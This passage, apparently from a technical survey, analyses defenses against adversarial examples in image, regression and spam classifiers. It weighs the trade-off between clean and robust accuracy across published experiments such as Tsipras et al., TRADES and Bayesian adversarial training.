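$$\pi(v) = \max\Big\{0,\; \max_i \frac{U^u_i(v) - G_i}{U^u_i(v) + U^d_i(v)}\Big\}.$$

Suppose there is one type of attacker, and the defender caps his expected gain at 1. If a fraud would earn him 10 undetected and cost him 5 if caught, she flags it with probability 9/15, or 0.6, so his expected gain is $0.4 \times 10 - 0.6 \times 5 = 1$. She never flags a fraud that would earn him only 1, which avoids false alarms on legitimate transactions that look the same. She therefore has to tune only the cap for each type, however many possible inputs there are.

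The basic game assumes that both sides know the prior, the payoffs and the distribution of legitimate inputs. Roussillon and Loiseau's training method learns the ceilings from labeled data and doesn't require the defender to know the distribution of legitimate inputs. The defender still needs a list of attacker types and some knowledge of their payoffs. An attacker whose goals are not on the list could gain more than any of the ceilings allow.

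## Does averaging over attacks preserve accuracy on clean data?

Averaging over attacks keeps clean accuracy high if the defender thinks attacks are rare, or if the data allow a classifier to be both accurate and robust. Otherwise, it can reduce clean accuracy as much as adversarial training does. In most published experiments, networks trained on a distribution of attacks do better on clean data than adversarially trained networks, but these experiments tend to change several things at once. In a better-controlled comparison on CIFAR10, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about eight percentage points, and training on a distribution recovered at most about one of them.

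### Why protection can lower clean accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2019) illustrates the conflict with a simple model. Each input has a label $y = \pm 1$, one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each weak feature is normally distributed with variance 1 and a small mean, $\eta y$. With 10,000 weak features and $\eta = 0.03$, the sign of any one weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time. But their sum divided by 100, written $S$, has mean $3y$ and variance 1, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time.

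An attacker who can move every feature by 0.06 can shift the mean of each weak feature from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$. A classifier that relies on $S$ is then right only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign. Adversarial training therefore produces a classifier that ignores the weak features and is 95% accurate with or without an attack, almost five points below what the weak features achieve on clean data.

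Now suppose the defender expects a share $\pi$ of inputs to arrive with this attack. The expected accuracy of the weak features is

$$0.9987\,(1-\pi) + 0.0013\,\pi \approx 0.9987 - 0.9973\,\pi,$$

so the strong feature is the better choice once $\pi$ exceeds about 4.9%.

She can do better by combining the features. A flexible enough classifier that minimizes the average loss will learn the true odds of each label given the input it receives. The strong feature changes these odds by a factor of $0.95/0.05 = 19$. The weak features change them by a factor of at most $(1-\pi)/\pi$, because even an extreme value of $S$ may be the result of an attack. If $\pi$ is 5%, this limit is also 19, so for any larger $\pi$ the strong feature decides every case. (If $\pi$ were above 95%, the classifier would read the weak features in reverse, because this attack is fixed and does not respond to the classifier.)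 The best classifier for each forecast has these accuracies:

| Share of inputs she expects to be attacked | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.9% | 0.6% |
| 2% | 99.9% | 0.7% |
| 4.9% | 99.8% | 2.9% |
| 5% to 95% | 95% | 95% |

In this model, averaging preserves clean accuracy only when the defender thinks attacks are rare, and her classifier then fails against almost every attack. There is hardly any compromise available between clean accuracy and robustness.

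Tsipras and colleagues proved that, in this example, any classifier's accuracy under attack is at most 19 times its clean error rate. The weak features of an attacked input from class 1 look just like those of a clean input from class −1. The two kinds of input differ only in how often the strong feature equals 1, which is 95% of the time for the attacked inputs and 5% for the clean ones. So if a classifier answers 1 on some share of the attacked inputs, it must wrongly answer 1 on at least one-nineteenth of that share of the clean inputs. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore be right on at most 19% of attacked inputs, however the defender trained it.

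### Do images force the same choice?

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed TRADES, split a classifier's error rate under attack into its clean error rate and its boundary error rate. The boundary error rate is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that an attacker can push across its decision boundary. Dong, Deng and colleagues tested networks on CIFAR10 with attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8/255. Their ordinary network misclassified 5.2% of clean images, and the attacks fooled it on the other 94.8%. Their adversarially trained network misclassified 13.1% of clean images, and the attacks fooled it on another 38.7%.

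TRADES has a weight that controls how much boundary errors count. When Dong, Deng and colleagues raised this weight from 1 to 6, clean accuracy fell from 88.0% to 84.0%, while accuracy under attack rose from 47.8% to 52.6%. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) tested a method that draws its attacks by Langevin sampling. On CIFAR10, raising the method's trade-off parameter also lowered clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy for both network sizes tested. Drawing attacks at random therefore does not remove the trade-off by itself.

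But the split doesn't prove that a defender must accept more clean errors to get fewer boundary errors, because both could in principle be zero. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang et al., 2020) argues that this is possible on standard image collections. If images from different classes are always more than $2\epsilon$ apart, an image moved by $\epsilon$ is still closer to its original than to any image of another class. A classifier that picks the nearest class would then be right on every clean image and every attacked one. In CIFAR10, the closest two training images with different labels are about 0.21 apart in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, while the usual attack moves each pixel by at most 0.031. The model of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't meet this condition, because the weak features of its two classes overlap.

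Yang and colleagues show that an accurate and robust classifier exists, but a defender still has to learn it from a limited number of training images. Robey and colleagues cite work on learning problems where an ordinary classifier needs a finite number of examples but a robust one can need arbitrarily many. If lack of data is a large part of the problem, the loss of clean accuracy should shrink with more data and larger networks, and it has. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues used very large networks and synthetic training images to reach about 94% clean accuracy on CIFAR10 and 74% under attack.

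### The MNIST results

Arce and colleagues tested their framework on MNIST with small Bayesian convolutional networks. They attacked each network with 50 steps of PGD, allowing changes of up to 2 in the $\ell_2$ norm. The October 2025 version of their paper gives these results:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Clean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 96% | 6% | 0.12 |
| Adversarial training | 87% | 14% | 2.82 |
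| Noisy one-step attacks only | 84% | 58% | 2.90 |
| Noisy one-step attacks, half clean data | 96% | 67% | 0.37 |
| Mixture of attacks (MIX) | 97% | 70% | 0.22 |
| Learned generator only | 59% | 47% | 9.24 |
| Learned generator, half clean data | 96% | 60% | 0.38 |

Three of the networks trained on distributions of attacks match the clean accuracy of the undefended network and are far more robust. Their lead over the adversarially trained network is much too large to be chance, since most of the standard deviations are between 1 and 3 percentage points. The differences among the three are less certain. MIX did 3 points better under attack than the network trained on noisy one-step attacks with half clean data, but that network's result had a standard deviation of 6 points.

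The MIX network chose the correct labels for clean images as often as the undefended network, but it gave them less probability, so its clean loss was almost twice as high. Arce and colleagues also tested two defenses that infer the original image from an altered one. These were more accurate under PGD, at 81% and 77%, but their clean accuracy fell to 89% and 87%. Arce and colleagues blame this drop on their crude approximations, which smooth the predictions too much.

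### Clean data, noise and a weak baseline

Arce and colleagues conclude that including clean images in training protects clean accuracy, and that randomness in the attack helps further. The table clearly supports the claim about clean images. Including them raised clean accuracy from 84% to 96% with noisy one-step attacks, and from 59% to 96% with the learned generator. Accuracy under attack also rose, by 9 and 13 points respectively, when it should have fallen if clean and robust accuracy were in conflict here. The networks given only attacked images had probably trained badly.

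In the Bayesian model, training on half clean data means giving "no attack" a probability of one half. Defenders used this mix long before anyone justified it that way. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the losses on clean and attacked images equally.

The adversarial training in the table also used half clean data. In Bayesian terms, this defender is unsure whether an attack will come, so her attack distribution isn't a point mass. She searches for attacks with a single gradient step, which can find an input much less damaging than the worst one in the ball. Her training therefore differs in two ways from the min-max problem that Arce and colleagues derive as a special case. The experiment compares one uncertain defender with another, so it doesn't test whether uncertainty is better than certainty about the worst attack.

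This baseline differs from the noisy one-step network with half clean data mainly in lacking Gaussian noise. With the noise, clean accuracy was 96% instead of 87%, and accuracy under PGD was 67% instead of 14%. Arce and colleagues attribute the improvement to their probabilistic model of the attacker, but noise can help for other reasons.

Averaging over attacks can prevent a known failure of one-step training, in which a network learns to resist a single large step but remains defenseless against several small ones. On CIFAR10, a network that Dong, Deng and colleagues trained with FGSM was 93.8% accurate on clean images and 79.9% accurate under FGSM, but only 0.1% accurate under 20 steps of PGD. In *Make Some Noise* (2022), De Jorge and colleagues showed that adding strong noise to the image before taking the gradient step prevents this failure.

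The explanation only partly fits Arce and colleagues' baseline. A collapsed network usually does well on clean images and one-step attacks, but the baseline was 44% accurate under a one-step attack, compared with 81% for the noisy network. Arce and colleagues also add noise after the gradient step, whereas de Jorge and colleagues add it before.

The baseline's loss on clean data is 2.82, higher than the 2.30 of a classifier that gives every digit a probability of one tenth. Since the baseline gets 87% of clean digits right, it must be extremely confident in many of its mistakes. It was also less accurate than the undefended network under an attack designed to raise uncertainty, at 79% against 89%.

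A published result suggests that adversarial training doesn't have to lower clean accuracy on MNIST by nine points. Mądry and colleagues trained a network with many-step PGD and reported 98.8% accuracy on clean data and more than 89% under attack. Their robust accuracy isn't directly comparable, because their attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.3. Such a change can have an $\ell_2$ length of 8.4, far above the limit of 2 in the later experiment. But an attacker with an $\ell_2$ limit of 2 can turn four pixels from black to white, which Mądry's attacker couldn't do. Their network was also larger and not Bayesian. Still, its clean accuracy makes it unlikely that the worst-case objective itself caused the baseline's 87%.

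### An experiment that would isolate uncertainty

To test whether uncertainty about the attacker helps, a defender could train three groups of networks with the same architecture, share of clean images and number of gradient steps. The first group would train on the strongest attack that PGD finds. The second would train on PGD attacks whose size, goal and knowledge of the model vary according to her beliefs about the attacker, with the same average size as the first group's attacks. The third would train on the strongest attack plus random noise that varies the attacks as much as her beliefs do but is unrelated to them. If the networks trained on her beliefs did no better than those trained on noise, she could attribute any gain over the first group to noise.

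She would also need to vary the share of clean images within each group and plot clean accuracy against robust accuracy. Otherwise a method might look better on clean data only because it gave up more robustness. Lowering the weight on boundary errors was enough to raise TRADES's clean accuracy by four points, but its accuracy under attack fell by almost five. A method improves the trade-off only if it raises clean accuracy at the same robustness, or robustness at the same clean accuracy.

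The network trained on her forecast should do well against attackers drawn from that forecast, so she should also test the networks against attackers who behave differently, including one who searches for the worst input with more steps than she used in training.

### Regression

Arce and colleagues also trained networks to predict numbers, and measured the typical size of the errors (the root mean squared error). Adversarial training did badly here too:

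| Training | Wine, clean | Wine, PGD | Energy, clean | Energy, PGD | Housing, clean | Housing, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.75 | 15.19 | 2.32 | 8.55 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Adversarial training | 0.76 | 6.46 | 2.41 | 6.26 | 0.31 | 1.69 |
| Mixture of attacks | 0.74 | 1.09 | 2.27 | 2.93 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Learned generator, half clean data | 0.79 | 0.90 | 2.25 | 3.71 | 0.33 | 0.41 |

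On the wine and energy data, training on a distribution of attacks greatly reduced errors under attack and hardly changed errors on clean data. But on the clean energy data, the average negative log-likelihood rose from 0.64 without a defense to 1.50 with the mixture and 1.75 with the generator, so the networks' uncertainty estimates became less accurate.

The California housing results, which appear only in the supplement, are much less favorable. The mixture had larger errors than the undefended network both on clean data and under PGD, although it did better against an attack that also targets the network's uncertainty. The generator reduced the error under PGD by only 0.02 and raised the clean error by almost two thirds. Adversarial training nearly quadrupled the error under PGD compared with no defense, which is further evidence that this baseline was not working properly.

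### Adversarial distributional training on CIFAR10

Dong, Deng and colleagues came closer to a fair test. They compared a baseline trained on many-step PGD attacks with their own method, which replaces each attack with a distribution of attacks, and used the same type of network for both. They also tested on CIFAR100, which has similar photographs in 100 classes, and SVHN, which has photographs of house numbers. They counted an image as correct under attack only if the network resisted every attack they tried.

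| Training | CIFAR10, clean | CIFAR10, attacked | CIFAR100, clean | CIFAR100, attacked | SVHN, clean | SVHN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% | 78.6% | 0.0% | 96.1% | 2.1% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 86.9% | 48.3% | 61.5% | 24.5% | 95.1% | 73.4% |
| Distribution fitted to each image | 86.9% | 50.6% | 62.7% | 27.1% | 95.7% | 75.6% |
| Distribution from a network | 87.8% | 50.0% | 62.8% | 26.9% | 95.7% | 75.0% |
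| Implicit distribution | 88.0% | 49.8% | 64.1% | 26.8% | 95.6% | 74.1% |

All three versions were more robust than adversarial training on every dataset, and their clean accuracy was the same or higher, so they improved the trade-off between the two. But on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 they recovered only a small part of the clean accuracy that adversarial training loses. The best version on CIFAR10 recovered 1.1 of the 7.9 points lost, and the best on CIFAR100 recovered 2.6 of 17.1. On SVHN the best version recovered more than half, but the loss was only one point. Dong, Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are still less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones.

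The method can also be combined with TRADES. With the weight on boundary errors at 1, fitting a distribution to each image raised clean accuracy from 88.0% to 89.7% and accuracy under attack from 47.8% to 49.1%. With the weight at 6, the gain in clean accuracy was smaller, at 0.6 points, and the gain under attack was slightly larger, at 1.6 points.

Better tuning of the baseline narrows the gap. Other researchers had found that stopping adversarial training early and choosing a suitable weight decay produced more robust models. When Dong, Deng and colleagues used those settings for all the methods, along with a deeper network, the baseline's accuracy under 100 steps of PGD was 54.2%, up from 49.4% in the earlier experiment. Training on distributions then added 0.2 to 0.8 points under attack and 0.1 to 1.0 on clean images. The tables don't show how much results vary between training runs,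 so gains this small may partly be luck.

The gains do not seem to come from making damaging inputs harder for gradient searches to find. Dong, Deng and colleagues also tested the networks with an attack that estimates gradients from a network's outputs. The strongest version left the PGD-trained network with 54.4% accuracy and the networks trained on distributions with 55.7% to 56.3%.

Extra computation could explain some of the advantage, since fitting a distribution to each image takes about five times as long as PGD. But the version that gets its distributions from a network had similar results with only one random draw per image, so the variety of the attacks may have helped. Because that variety comes from the reward for spread and not from beliefs about any attacker, the method's success is evidence for searching the ball more broadly rather than for forecasting attackers.

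### The earlier Bayesian experiments

Gallego and colleagues compared their defense with adversarial training on MNIST, using a network with a single hidden layer of 50 units. They trained it for five passes through 50,000 digits and tested it on 10,000 more, under FGSM and PGD attacks of increasing strength. They report that their network was substantially more robust, but they plot the results without giving accuracy figures for clean or attacked images. Their training also differs in several ways at once, because it includes clean images, penalizes differences between the scores of clean and attacked images, and averages the predictions of several copies of the network. Any of these differences, rather than uncertainty about the attacker, could explain the gain.

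In the spam experiments, classifiers that accounted for an attacker did better on attacked email than ordinary classifiers did on clean email. In Gallego Alcalá's thesis, a logistic regression and a neural network scored 93.1% and 93.7% on clean email with ordinary training, and 94.6% and 96.0% on attacked email after robust training. He suggests that the presence of an adversary has a regularizing effect, meaning that it keeps the classifier from fitting accidental features of the training data. *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* offers the same explanation for a naive Bayes filter, a simple classifier that treats words as independent of one another given the class. That filter did better on attacked email when combined with a model of the attacker than it did alone on clean email. Naveiro and colleagues found the same in their 2018 experiments.

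These results don't show whether the defense improves or reduces accuracy on clean email, because the table in the thesis has no entry for the robust classifiers there. An attack can also make spam easier to recognize, so a filter's accuracy could be higher on attacked email than on clean email. For example, if spammers keep adding the same few innocent words, a filter that has seen this in training can treat unusual combinations of those words as a warning sign.

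Averaging could also help for reasons unrelated to attacks. Gallego Alcalá's robust classifiers combine five samples of the parameters, which often predicts better than using a single classifier. The naive Bayes filter incorrectly treats words as independent, which can make it overconfident, and summing over possible original messages may correct some of that. He could have separated these effects by combining five samples trained only on clean email and testing all the classifiers on both clean and attacked email.

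Gallego and colleagues also do not report how accurate their defense was on clean programs in their malware experiment. Their ordinary classifier was 68% accurate on clean programs, and the defense was 66% accurate on attacked ones.

### Robustness to random changes

The strongest claim comes from Robey and colleagues, who say that ignoring a small share of random changes removes almost all of the loss in clean accuracy in certain high-dimensional problems. On CIFAR10, they measured how often networks resisted 99% of the random changes in an $\ell_\infty$ ball, and their method beat every alternative by six percentage points.

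In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier can have this kind of robustness with almost no loss of clean accuracy. If each of the 10,000 weak features moves by 0.06 in a random direction, $S$ typically moves by only 0.06, compared with 6 when an attacker chooses the directions. For 99.8% of inputs, a classifier that uses only the weak features is correct on at least 99% of these random changes. It passes Robey and colleagues' test almost perfectly without losing any clean accuracy, but a deliberate attack of the same size reduces its accuracy to 0.13%.

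Robey and colleagues note that training on the plain average over random changes does not make classifiers robust enough to small perturbations. The norm of the loss and the exponentially weighted loss both give more weight to damaging changes, but Robey and colleagues object that the norm takes too much computation during training and the exponentially weighted loss has unstable gradients when it puts a lot of weight on the worst attacks. A defender who wants protection from a deliberate attacker needs that extra weight, but it also brings back the conflict with clean accuracy on data like those of Tsipras and colleagues.
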